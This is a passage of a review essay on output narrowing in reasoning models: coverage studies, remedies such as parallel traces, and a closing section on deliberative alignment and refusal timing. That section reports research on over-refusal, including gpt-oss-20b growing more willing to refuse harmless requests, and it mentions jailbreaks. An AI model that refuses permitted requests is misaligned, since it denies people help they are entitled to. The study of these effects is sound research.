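| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Both measures of breadth peaked early and then fell while accuracy rose. The final model found at least as many solutions as the untrained one, but that comparison isn't very informative because the untrained model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format.

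Zhou and Li grouped the solutions by their first number and operation. One group of solutions for making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, begins "4 ×". In groups it rarely used, the final model reached a solution 1.8% of the time without help, and 21.2% of the time when the researchers supplied only the opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 50, the model reached a solution 11.3% of the time when given an opening. Training had made the model better at completing these solutions but less likely to begin them.

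This is the clearest case of narrowing across traces. The trace itself is very unlikely to be the cause, because most of the loss occurs before the first calculation. Zhou and Li found a similar early loss of variety in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on ordinary mathematics tests, though mistakes later in the trace mattered more on those tests. They also found that a model trained by imitation kept more than twice as much of the solution space in Countdown, so training for accuracy doesn't always have this effect.

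### Choices that the training data don't explain

Imitation can reduce coverage too. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace this to "forks in the road", places where a training example takes one of several possible routes without giving enough information to work out why. Their puzzles work like this small one, which asks for t:

p = 5; q = p + 3; r = q + 2; s = p + 4; t = s + 6.

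Starting from p, a solver can calculate either q or s next, but only s leads to t. A training example that begins "s = 9" shows the right choice but omits the search that led to it. An example that works backwards from t leaves no choice unexplained, because t depends only on s, and s depends only on p.

The researchers trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on either backward or forward solutions. With backward solutions, coverage quickly became almost perfect and stayed there. With forward solutions, single-attempt accuracy rose steadily, but coverage over many attempts rose and then fell. By the end, the model was highly confident in its choice at the fork, even when it chose the wrong branch.

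This confidence makes repeated attempts less useful. A model that picks between two branches at random is right half the time, and at least one of eight attempts will be right 99.6% of the time. Suppose instead that the model has learned an unreliable cue that picks the right branch for 60% of puzzles, and it follows the cue on every attempt. Its accuracy rises to 60%, but its coverage is also 60%, however many times it tries.

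Working backwards might simply have been easier, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested examples that kept the forward order but added a short explanation of why each branch was the right one. With these explanations, coverage no longer collapsed. The harmful examples were those that left out the reasoning behind the choice.

The arrangement of the data also mattered in a more realistic test. The researchers trained models on school mathematics solutions, always half in ordinary language and half as computer programs. When each problem appeared in only one form, the models increasingly favored one form for each new problem, and coverage over many attempts eventually fell sharply. When every problem appeared in both forms, coverage fell only slightly.

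Larger models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were also sensitive to their first word. Starting with "Okay" tended to produce a long trace with backtracking, while "To" tended to produce a short, direct one. Nguyen and colleagues recovered some of the lost coverage by varying these openings, so the models could still produce at least some of the alternatives.

### Switching the reasoning off

If writing a reasoning trace narrows a model's answers, the model should give more varied answers when it doesn't write one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this with Olmo 3, an open family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Its Think models write a reasoning trace, and its Instruct models answer directly. For each prompt, they drew 16 responses, removed any traces, and measured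 how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table gives average changes over 15 tasks, as percentages of the base model's variety.

| Training stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example responses | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse responses | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

The base model's 16 answers had an average Vendi score of about 3.4, compared with about 1.8 for both finished models. On school mathematics, the score was about 1.3.

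Karouzos and colleagues switched off Think's reasoning by giving it an empty trace. Its answers remained about as similar to one another as before, although the intervention did affect the model: accuracy fell by 18% on school mathematics and 32% on geometry. Instruct, which writes no trace, had also ended up with little variety in its answers. Both results suggest that the loss of variety lies in the trained model and that writing a trace contributes little to it.

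The paper's claim that variety did not recover on any task is slightly too strong. On story writing, training had reduced the average distance between answers from 0.54 to 0.20, and removing the reasoning raised it by 0.046. On a test of following instructions, it rose by 0.025 after falling by 0.153. The comparison without reasoning is also limited because Think had not been trained to answer with an empty trace. Its training examples included reasoning, which might have shaped its answers in ways that persist when the trace is removed. Instruct is not a fully independent comparison either, because its training started from an early version of Think.

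The Olmo results seem to conflict with those of Yue and colleagues. In Olmo, imitating the traces of two stronger models removed most of the variety, and reinforcement learning then removed little more. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the variety. Yue and colleagues found that imitation raised coverage and reinforcement learning lowered it.

Much of the difference comes from the use of two measures. Wrong answers add variety, so a model that becomes more accurate tends to give more similar answers even if it can solve more problems. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 57% to 64% remained on mathematics and 83% on following instructions. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems in a single attempt, against 81.2% for Instruct, but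 95.7% in 16 attempts, against 98.2%. The gap at 16 attempts amounts to only four of HumanEval's 164 problems.

A loss of variety matters more for questions on which people disagree. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics, the variety of Think's answers fell by 78%. Variety here was measured by how similar the answers were in meaning, which doesn't show whether they take the same side. A separate program that detects contradictions still found many between Think's answers and fewer between Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions in Think's answers reflected several coherent viewpoints or just inconsistency.

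### Reasoning and research ideas

In some other experiments, reasoning changes the spread of answers considerably. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, collected 11,683 scientific papers and identified four to eight earlier studies behind each one. They gave models the titles and abstracts of the earlier studies and asked for a new idea. Another model then sorted each idea by motivation and by method, with seven categories for each.

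The normalised entropy of Qwen3-8B's motivations fell from 0.658 without reasoning to 0.481 with it, where 1 means all seven kinds of motivation are equally common. The first column of figures below gives these entropies as an effective number of kinds.

| Source of ideas | Effective number of motivations | Motivated by connecting separate work | Method combines existing approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
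| Published papers | 6.1 | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 3.6 | 49.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 2.5 | 71.1% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | 3.8 | 52.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 3.3 | 59.1% | 30.7% |

Even without reasoning, both models tended to propose ideas that combined existing lines of work, and reasoning strengthened this tendency. Individual ideas did not get worse, and the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that the labelling model marked as superficial combinations fell from 20.6% to 11.0%. Someone who judged the ideas one at a time might well prefer those written with reasoning and not notice how many had the same form.

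These figures measure variety across thousands of prompts, with one idea for each. They don't show how much a model's ideas would vary if someone asked it the same question repeatedly. The average entropy within a prompt can't be higher than the overall figure, but reasoning might not have changed that average. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the papers came from thousands of research teams. A single scientist who had to propose 11,683 ideas might also reuse the same formula often.

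### Reasoning and random choices

When someone asks for a random number, the right amount of spread depends on the request. In *UNPREDICTABENCH*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw values from a known distribution, such as the number of faulty parts in a batch when each part has a stated chance of failing. They asked each question 100 times and used a statistical test to compare the answers with 10,000 true draws. A model failed if a mismatch that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

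The researchers tested reasoning on 398 of these problems, which described the distribution in words or in computer code. The table gives the share of problems each model passed. For the last column, they took numbers from the reasoning traces instead of the final answers.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, final answers | Numbers in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 35.4% | 36.4% | 13.3% |
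| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.8% | 23.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.0% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 5.8% |

Reasoning improved the final answers of three of the four models, by between 4 and 14 problems. The paper's text reports an improvement for all four, but its figures show none for Qwen3.5-35B. These small gains are evidence against the idea that reasoning always pushes a model towards a single answer. Working out the distribution may help a model choose a more suitable range of values.

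Abaskohi and colleagues take the low scores for numbers in the Nemotron and DeepSeek traces as a sign that these models keep returning to the same candidates. That is plausible, but numbers from one trace are not independent draws. A model that calculates an average and then checks it will write the same number several times without considering it as an answer more than once. Qwen3.5-35B tended to repeat a single final answer although its traces contained a wider range of numbers, so some of the narrowing seems to have happened when it selected a final answer.

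### Reasoning and factual recall

On factual questions, reasoning can make a model's answers either more or less consistent. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, drawing eight answers to each question with reasoning and eight without. They counted how often a model gave at least one correct answer and how often nearly all its answers were correct.

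Suppose a model is asked eight times where the band Oasis played its first show, and without reasoning it never names the right venue. If reasoning leads it to try several venues, it might get two of the eight answers right. Its coverage has improved, but its answers are now more scattered. If reasoning instead helps it remember the venue, all eight answers might be right, so coverage also improves but the answers agree.

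The Gemini and GPT-5 models, which were trained to reason, mostly showed the second pattern. With reasoning on, they were more likely to give at least one correct answer and to be correct nearly every time. Three Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt asked them to, showed the first pattern. With reasoning, they were more likely to find the right answer at least once but less likely to give it consistently. GPT-4.1, also prompted to reason, improved modestly on both measures.

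Calderon and colleagues are cautious about concluding that training determines whether reasoning widens or narrows the answers, because the models also differ in size and in the rest of their training. Even so, the results show that a narrower spread can come with better coverage. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models trained to reason could complete in their original context but could not reliably recall when asked directly. Recalling these facts required no chain of deductions, so the trace probably helped by bringing related information into the text.

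### Agreement, accuracy and confidence

People often treat agreement among repeated answers as a sign of confidence, and some systems use the most common answer as the final one. Voting this way works best when correct answers agree and wrong ones differ. Karouzos and colleagues found that a vote among 16 answers raised the Olmo base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 points, but raised Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, which left little room to improve, and its answers also agreed too closely for a vote to add much information.

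A fairer comparison is between two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. One was Think with its reasoning switched off, and the other had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The second model's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

Voting can also lower accuracy. For every Olmo model, the most common answer was less accurate than a single answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. If a model has settled on a misconception, further samples repeat it, and a user who checks for agreement will become more confident in a wrong answer.

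The confidence that a model states in words is different from the spread of its answers. Reasoning could lower stated confidence by exposing a doubtful step, or raise it by supplying arguments for a first guess. The two studies of confidence described earlier don't settle the question. Hiremath and Hiremath's test of their lock-in model had too many missing ratings, and He and colleagues used a judge model's ratings of the text instead of the models' own statements.

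The factual-recall results give some reason for optimism about using agreement to judge which answers to trust, since the models trained to reason became more consistent on questions they answered correctly. But Calderon and colleagues' measure counts only correct answers. If reasoning also made the models repeat their wrong answers more consistently, agreement could rise without becoming a better guide.

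## Trials of methods meant to keep alternatives open

If early narrowing causes wrong answers, keeping alternatives open longer should produce more right answers for the same amount of computing. Most of the proposed remedies raise accuracy, but they usually also give the model more attempts, more training or a better way to choose between answers. Any of these could help even if the model commits as early as before. The conclusions we can draw from a trial therefore depend on what the researchers compared the remedy with.

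### Rewarding confidence that builds

Gai and colleagues call their training method progressive confidence shaping. For each attempt at a problem, it adds these steps to the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which scores attempts against their group's average:

1. Cut the trace at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length.
2. Force ten answers at each cut and record the share that are correct. The six shares form the confidence trajectory.
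3. Multiply the shares by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 in turn, and add up the results.
4. Multiply the total by a constant that sets the method's strength, and subtract it from the attempt's score relative to its group.

A negative total is therefore a bonus. The table works through four invented trajectories, with the constant set to 1.

| Trajectory | Share correct at each cut | Total | Change in score |
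|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 90% at every cut | 0 | None |
| Steady rise | 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | −0.70 | +0.70 |
| Sudden jump halfway | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100%, 100%, 100% | −0.90 | +0.90 |
| Wrong from the start | 0% at every cut | 0 | None |

The six weights add up to zero, so a flat trajectory gets no bonus. The sudden jump gets the largest possible bonus, so the method doesn't specifically favour a gradual rise in confidence.

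The last row matters more. As in their Countdown tests, Gai and colleagues count agreement with the correct answer instead of the model's own answer. This lets them reuse the program that already checks answers, and it gives partial credit to failed attempts that had the right answer at some point. The method rewards traces that start without the correct answer and then find it. But a trace that settles on a wrong answer in its first line scores zero throughout, just like one that wavers between wrong answers, so the method doesn't penalise the most harmful kind of early commitment.

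The results were still impressive, especially on the harder version of Countdown, which used four numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100.

| Test and model size | Ordinary training | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Countdown, one attempt (3 billion) | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Easier Countdown, one attempt (3 billion) | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Science questions, one attempt (8 billion) | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard mathematics, one attempt (7 billion) | 32.2% | 35.1% |
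| AIME 2025, coverage in 64 attempts (1.5 billion) | 36.7% | 43.3% |

Accuracy on hard Countdown rose by 42 points, to 3.2 times its previous level, and the share of traces with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Much of that drop follows from the higher accuracy, because the checker flags any final equation that misses the target. Among correct answers, the share fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. The gain on AIME was 6.6 points, or two more problems out of 30.

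Part of the Countdown gain probably comes from a richer training signal. Unlike ordinary training, shaping can reward partial progress even when every attempt at a problem fails. To remove this effect, Gai and colleagues applied shaping only to correct attempts. Accuracy still rose by 24 points, which they credit to the penalty for premature confidence. But this version also rewards success more strongly, because the final cut carries the largest negative weight and a correct attempt therefore usually gets a bonus. Giving every correct attempt a fixed bonus of the same average size would show whether the shape of the trajectory matters. Shaping also requires 60 forced answers per attempt, which ordinary training does not.

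Repeated attempts give better evidence that shaping kept options open. On hard Countdown, going from one attempt to 128 raised the ordinary model's coverage only from 19.1% to 24.0%, while the shaped model's reached 81.2%. The ordinary model's small gain suggests that it had few alternatives to its first answer, although it could also mean that its training had stalled.

Gai and colleagues also tested faithfulness by adding misleading hints to mathematics questions. A program searched the traces for any acknowledgement of the hint. With shaping, the share of traces that acknowledged it rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, another set of mathematics problems. They conclude that shaping makes models more transparent. The increases fit that conclusion, but most traces still didn't mention the hint, and a mention shows faithfulness only if the hint influenced the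 answer.

### Training from failed openings

Kim and colleagues trained a model to recover from its own bad starts. They chose 2,147 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model little on such problems, because nearly every attempt earns the same reward. For each problem, they took one of the rare wrong responses and kept only its opening, cut at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time. They then trained the model to continue from these openings.

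The table compares this with other training data. The last two columns come from the recovery test described earlier and show the change in accuracy after the first 30% of a response.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on five mathematics tests | After a wrong opening | After a correct opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6% | −12.0 points | +20.0 points |
| The same problems without openings | 40.7% | −13.1 points | +16.5 points |
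| New problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% | −16.9 points | +19.1 points |
| The same problems with failed openings | 44.5% | −6.5 points | +12.1 points |

The failed openings clearly mattered, since training on the same problems without them had no effect. But training on new problems of medium difficulty raised accuracy almost as much, while making recovery worse. Most of the accuracy gain therefore seems to come from training at a useful level of difficulty. The better recovery is a separate effect that added little to overall accuracy.

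Kim and colleagues describe the smaller benefit from correct openings as a mild trade-off. Some trade-off is unavoidable under the formulas given earlier, because both effects shrink when openings matter less. The model may have learned to abandon bad openings, or, because each model continued from its own responses, it may now write openings that commit it to less. Testing every model on the same failed openings would distinguish between these explanations.

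### Cutting back and restarting

Another approach is to delete the mistake. Chen and colleagues, who labelled thinking traps, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read a trace and predict where the trap is and how likely the reasoning model is to escape it. If the predicted chance of escape is below 60%, their system deletes everything from the trap onwards and lets the reasoning model continue from there. If the chance is 10% or lower, the system also raises the temperature or adds a request to rethink the problem from scratch.

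With restarting, average accuracy over five tests rose from 48.9% to 50.6% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 64.5% to 69.1% for an 8-billion-parameter distilled model, and from 67.0% to 68.5% for gpt-oss-20b. It fell from 80.6% to 79.2% for gpt-oss-120b. These comparisons don't adjust for token use, which was 31% higher overall with restarting.

Chen and colleagues also tried simpler versions on four of the tests. The first row below shows their average result without restarts on those four tests.

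| Method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| No restart | 54.0% | 71.5% |
| Best cut at a fixed position | 54.1% | 73.1% |
| Cut at every predicted trap | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Cut at predicted traps, with random escape estimates | 54.2% | 71.9% |
| Full method | 56.4% | 73.9% |

Cutting at every predicted trap helped the smaller model slightly and harmed the larger one, presumably because it threw away good work. The full method did better because it also estimated which traces needed help. This is a form of selection, and anyone who can spot failing traces can raise accuracy by having the model redo them. To test whether cutting at the trap matters, the researchers could have the model redo the same flagged traces from the beginning, with the same number of tokens. If that worked as well, keeping the correct reasoning before the trap would have contributed little.

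### Sharing notes between traces

In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, a model runs several traces for the same problem in parallel. Every few thousand tokens, it summarises each trace's progress in at most 256 tokens. Each trace receives summaries from a few others, and the model continues it with these summaries in its text.

For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, sharing reduced the drop in accuracy after a bad opening from 19.88 points to 7.81. Sharing helped even when all 16 traces for a problem had bad openings, raising accuracy from 28.75% to 41.88%. Without sharing, four or five of the 16 traces would still have recovered, and their notes could help the others.

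This suggests the simpler alternative of letting the traces run separately and taking the most common answer. The next table gives averages over three mathematics tests, with 32 traces per problem.

| Distilled model | Single trace, no sharing | Single trace, sharing | Vote, no sharing | Vote, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23.6% | 25.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| 7 billion | 42.2% | 48.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
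| 14 billion | 53.3% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |

Sharing notes between traces made the average trace much better but hardly improved the vote. Most of what a trace got from the others was information that voting would have extracted anyway. Training the models to use the notes produced larger gains. Voting accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model then reached 65.6%, compared with 57.8% after similar training on traces without notes. At least for that model, sharing seems to add something that neither voting nor the extra training provides.

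The paper also tests whether variety among the shared summaries matters. Each trace received either the four summaries most similar to its own or the four least similar, so the amount of help was about the same. On a wider set of four tests, dissimilar summaries raised scores more than similar ones did, by 2.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.3 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 1.0 for QwQ-32B. The total gains over no sharing were 6.5, 6.1 and 4.6 points, so most of the benefit came from seeing any summaries at all. The similarity measure compared spelling, so two summaries could count as dissimilar while describing the same method.

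Notes were also less effective later in a trace. With QwQ-32B, they changed the direction of 18% of traces at 8,000 tokens but only 6% at 24,000. This is consistent with traces becoming harder to redirect, though traces that reach 24,000 tokens probably also involve harder problems.

### Fresh attempts and repeated ones

Keeping traces completely separate avoids the influence of earlier text, which *ParaThinker* calls "tunnel vision". The paper argues for parallel thinking, which means using computing power to generate several traces and combine them before using it to make any one trace longer.

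Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested why separate attempts work well. They compared fresh attempts at mathematics and programming problems with repeated ones, in which the model saw its previous answer or answers and tried again. For the same number of answers, fresh attempts were more accurate. The researchers then tested three explanations:

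- **Choosing between answers.** Fresh attempts normally end in a vote or another selection step. Applying the same step to repeated attempts narrowed the gap in programming but didn't close it.
- **Longer input.** Repeated attempts have more text to read. But adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a programming question left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy almost unchanged (62.2% without it and 63.2% with the most).
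- **Less exploration.** Repeated answers resembled each other more. For the same model's programs, average similarity was 0.966 when it saw all its earlier answers and 0.877 when it saw none.

This is some of the best evidence that earlier text reduces the range of later answers, because the same model produced both sets with no extra training. But the two conditions didn't use equal computing. After seeing several earlier answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, far fewer than in a fresh attempt. Making the repeated attempts equally long would show whether copying or shorter reasoning reduced the range.

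The narrowing was also reversible in two of the three models. When given error messages from the full set of tests, including those normally hidden from them, these models did as well with repeated attempts as with fresh ones. They could abandon an earlier answer when outside feedback showed it was wrong.

### Making parallel traces differ

Separate traces don't help much if they all follow the same reasoning. *Parallel-R1* (2025) describes a model that, partway through its reasoning, writes several paths separately, summarises them and continues from the summary. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, reproduced this model and had GPT-5-mini compare 1,156 pairs of paths. GPT-5-mini gave 61.81% of the pairs a similarity score of at least 0.9. The training reward depends on the final answer and the format, so two copies of one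 reliable method receive the same reward as two different methods.

Qian and colleagues added a small bonus when the two paths began with different tokens. They applied it in only two of every ten training steps to limit its influence. The table shows coverage on AIME 2025 for three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
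| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 33.3% | 48.3% | 56.0% |
| Parallel paths | 18.3% | 38.5% | 47.9% | 50.9% |
| Parallel paths with the bonus | 18.5% | 40.2% | 49.2% | 57.0% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the bonus fairly well, since both models branch in the same way. The bonus barely changed single-attempt results but raised coverage at 256 attempts by 6.1 points. That result was only one point, or about a third of a problem, above ordinary reinforcement learning, so the bonus mainly recovered coverage that parallel training had lost. The lead over ordinary training was larger at 16 attempts, but each parallel attempt may contain two paths, so comparing by tokens would be fairer.

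A model could also earn the bonus by starting one path with "First" and the other with "Let". Qian and colleagues acknowledge that different openings can lead to the same strategy. The paths did become less alike overall, in their wording and in their approach as rated by GPT-5-mini.

### Better choices from the same traces

*On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) divides parallel thinking into two stages, sampling the paths and combining their answers. Improving the second stage can raise accuracy even if the paths are no more varied. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model read parallel traces and reasoned about them before answering. This consistently beat a majority vote, and it could recover the correct answer when fewer than half of the 16 traces had reached it. In those cases, the correct answer was already among the traces, but the vote had not selected it. The extra reasoning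 could also have solved some problems from scratch. The researchers could test this by giving the model the same number of tokens without the traces.

Some systems change both stages at once. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, identify selection as the bottleneck. In their system, a model compares random pairs of candidate solutions, and the results are used to rank the candidates. The system discards the bottom quarter and revises the rest using the criticisms made during the comparisons. In eight rounds of calls to the model, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's effective rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, by 405 points. This large gain combines the effects of selection, revision and extra computing, so it is weak evidence about whether keeping alternatives open helped.

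*Parallel-Probe* (2026) takes the opposite approach and saves compute by stopping traces that drift away from the majority. This could test whether unusual traces are worth keeping. If they are, stopping them should do the most harm on problems where the majority is wrong.

### Varying the opening words

The simplest remedy changes only the first token. Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, on worked mathematics solutions and tested them on school mathematics problems. As in their puzzles, coverage over many attempts fell late in training. The researchers then made each attempt begin with a token drawn evenly from the eight most likely first tokens, and let the model continue from there.

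The method made little difference early in training but later recovered much of the lost coverage. It also worked better than raising the temperature, particularly with 8 to 32 attempts, so the benefit didn't come from randomness alone.

This trial avoids most of the problems with the others. It involves no further training or extra attempts, and better selection can't explain the result because measuring coverage involves no selection. However, some openings lead to longer traces, so the comparison should ideally match tokens as well as attempts.

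Like the Countdown experiment with supplied openings, this trial suggests that the model could still reach the missing solutions. But it concerns variety across traces, so it doesn't show that a model can escape a bad start it has already written. Someone who wants a single answer also still has to work out which attempt is right.

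## Safety decisions in models trained to reason about rules

Most of the remedies above were designed for problems with one checkable answer. A model deciding whether to help with a request can err by complying with a harmful one or by refusing a harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal. It could eliminate either error by always refusing or always complying, so a fall in one error rate is hard to interpret without the other. Deliberative alignment is supposed to reduce both errors by having the model reason about written rules before it replies. But if the model has already decided whether to comply when it starts to reason, the rules it cites may make no difference.

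### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) summarises the method, which Melody Guan and colleagues developed for the company's first reasoning models. It has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety examples.
2. Take requests sorted by type of risk, show a reasoning model the written rules for that type, and have it write a trace and a reply. A judge model that can see the rules filters the results.
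3. Delete the rules from these examples and fine-tune the model on the rest. The traces still refer to the rules, so the model learns to recall them.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the judge can still see the rules and helps to score the model's attempts.

Suppose a rule forbids instructions for making poisonous gas but allows safety advice, and a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Given this rule, the model might write that the question involves toxic fumes, that the rule allows warnings about accidents, and that it should therefore list the products to keep apart. The developers then remove the rule and train the model on the question, its reasoning and the reply.

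OpenAI wanted to fix two weaknesses of earlier safety training. Chat models had to respond instantly, even in difficult cases. They also had to infer the rules from many labelled examples, because developers used the written rules only to produce the labels. In OpenAI's tests, its o1 model resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without refusing harmless requests more often. These models are now old, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning about rules because o1 differed from the others in many ways.

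The training also doesn't prevent the model from committing to a decision early. Fine-tuning teaches it to write traces that cite the right rule, and reinforcement learning favours replies that follow that rule. A model could meet both goals by deciding at the first word and then finding a rule to match.

### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for signs of this in four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. One was gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless requests of kinds that models often refuse. Four classifiers judged whether each final reply was a refusal.

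A probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant replies, was 76% to 88%. The identity of the first token predicted the outcome much less well, with an AUC of at most 0.60 when the researchers pooled all the requests. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end.

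As with the probes described earlier, a good forecast isn't necessarily a decision, so Ri and colleagues also cut the traces. They wrote eight traces for each request, cut each one at every fifth of its length, and sampled eight final replies from each cut. If q is the share of those replies that refuse, the continuation variance is

4q(1 − q).

The variance is 0 if all the replies agree and 1 if they split evenly. If one reply in eight refuses, q, the fraction of replies that refuse, is 0.125 and the variance is 4 × 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.44. Even if each reply were a coin toss, the average variance would be only 0.875, because eight tosses usually don't split evenly. In all four models, the average variance was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace, and it fell further at later cuts.

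Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point, but continuation variance can't establish this. If the model refused in all eight replies when the trace was cut at 20% and complied in all eight when it was complete, the variance would be zero both times, even though the reasoning in between reversed the decision. The model also apparently had to reply immediately at each cut, which makes this a form of forced answering.

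Ri and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each request with reasoning and 32 without, and recorded whether most of them refused. Depending on the model and the type of request, the majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where reasoning did change the outcome, it mostly made the model more or less cautious overall. Three models became more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and gpt-oss-20b became more willing to refuse both, so no model improved on both kinds. Forcing the models to reason beyond their natural stopping point made little further difference.

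Ri and colleagues also examined traces that seem to switch between refusal and compliance. Three other language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once. To test whether a switch affected the final reply, the researchers sampled 100 replies from just before it and 100 from just after it. For 71% to 92% of switches, the refusal rate didn't change significantly. About three-quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the sampled replies already had the same outcome.

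Some of the other switches may have had effects that this test missed. With 100 replies on each side, a shift from 50% to 60% wouldn't be significant at the usual threshold. A sentence can also change where the reasoning is heading before it changes the immediate answer, as when the model in the binary-digits problem chose a better method. Still, the significant effects went in the direction of the new stance 87% to 98% of the time, so the models do sometimes act on what they write.

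### Requests that the trace decides

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) reached a more positive conclusion about reasoning's influence. They gave four models 1,946 requests, ranging from clearly harmful to borderline. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per request and five replies from each trace, and a program scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

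In all four models, replies from different traces varied more than replies from the same trace, which would not happen if the model always decided before it started reasoning. With gpt-oss-20b, replies from the same trace hardly varied, with an average standard deviation of 0.003. This shows that, for some requests, the text of the trace determines the outcome. It doesn't show how, because a complete trace will often contain the model's conclusion.

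Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in a reasoning trace the outcome was settled. They cut traces after each sentence and had the model finish its reasoning and reply ten times from each cut. They used 32 requests per model, chosen because the outcome varied widely between traces but hardly at all within one. In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the variation among the ten outcomes dropped sharply within the first few sentences, often after the first. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell gradually over the whole trace.

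The distilled model's early decisions seem to depend more on which opening sentence it happens to sample than on a judgement about the request. For one plainly harmful request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to opposite outcomes. Over 15 continuations each, one opening had an average compliance score of 0.98 and the other scored 0. The same sentences had similar effects on another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The trace decided the outcome here, but its opening sentence mattered more than any reasoning about harm.

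Deliberative alignment may explain the more gradual pattern in gpt-oss-20b, but the two models also differ in size, design and the rest of their training, and each was tested on its own set of 32 requests. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare two versions of one model, one trained on the rules and one not.

### How both results can be right

Much of the apparent conflict could come from the choice of requests. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their requests, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point of decision only in requests the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A probe can do well overall even if it can't predict those uncertain cases.

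The probe results that Ri and colleagues report are consistent with the reasoning deciding the outcome of a substantial minority of requests. Suppose the outcome is certain in advance for 70 of 100 requests, half of them refusals, and the probe predicts these perfectly. The other 30 are equally likely to end in refusal or compliance until the trace decides them, and half end in refusal. The probe would do no better than chance on those 30, but its AUC over all 100 requests would still be 0.955 and its balanced accuracy 85%, close to the best scores that Ri and colleagues report. The continuation variance is also consistent with such a minority. If 22% of the prefixes were still equally likely to lead to either outcome and the rest were settled, the average would be just under 0.2.

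The sampling procedures also differ. Ri and colleagues make the model reply immediately after a partial trace, while Yamaguchi and colleagues let it keep reasoning first. Suppose the first fifth of a trace about cleaning products mentions toxic fumes but hasn't reached the exception for safety advice. The model might refuse every time if it had to reply at that point, but find the exception and answer the question in half of its continuations if it could keep reasoning. The first procedure would then measure no uncertainty, while the second would measure a great deal. Both teams tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, so someone could run both procedures on the same requests and see how much of the disagreement remains.

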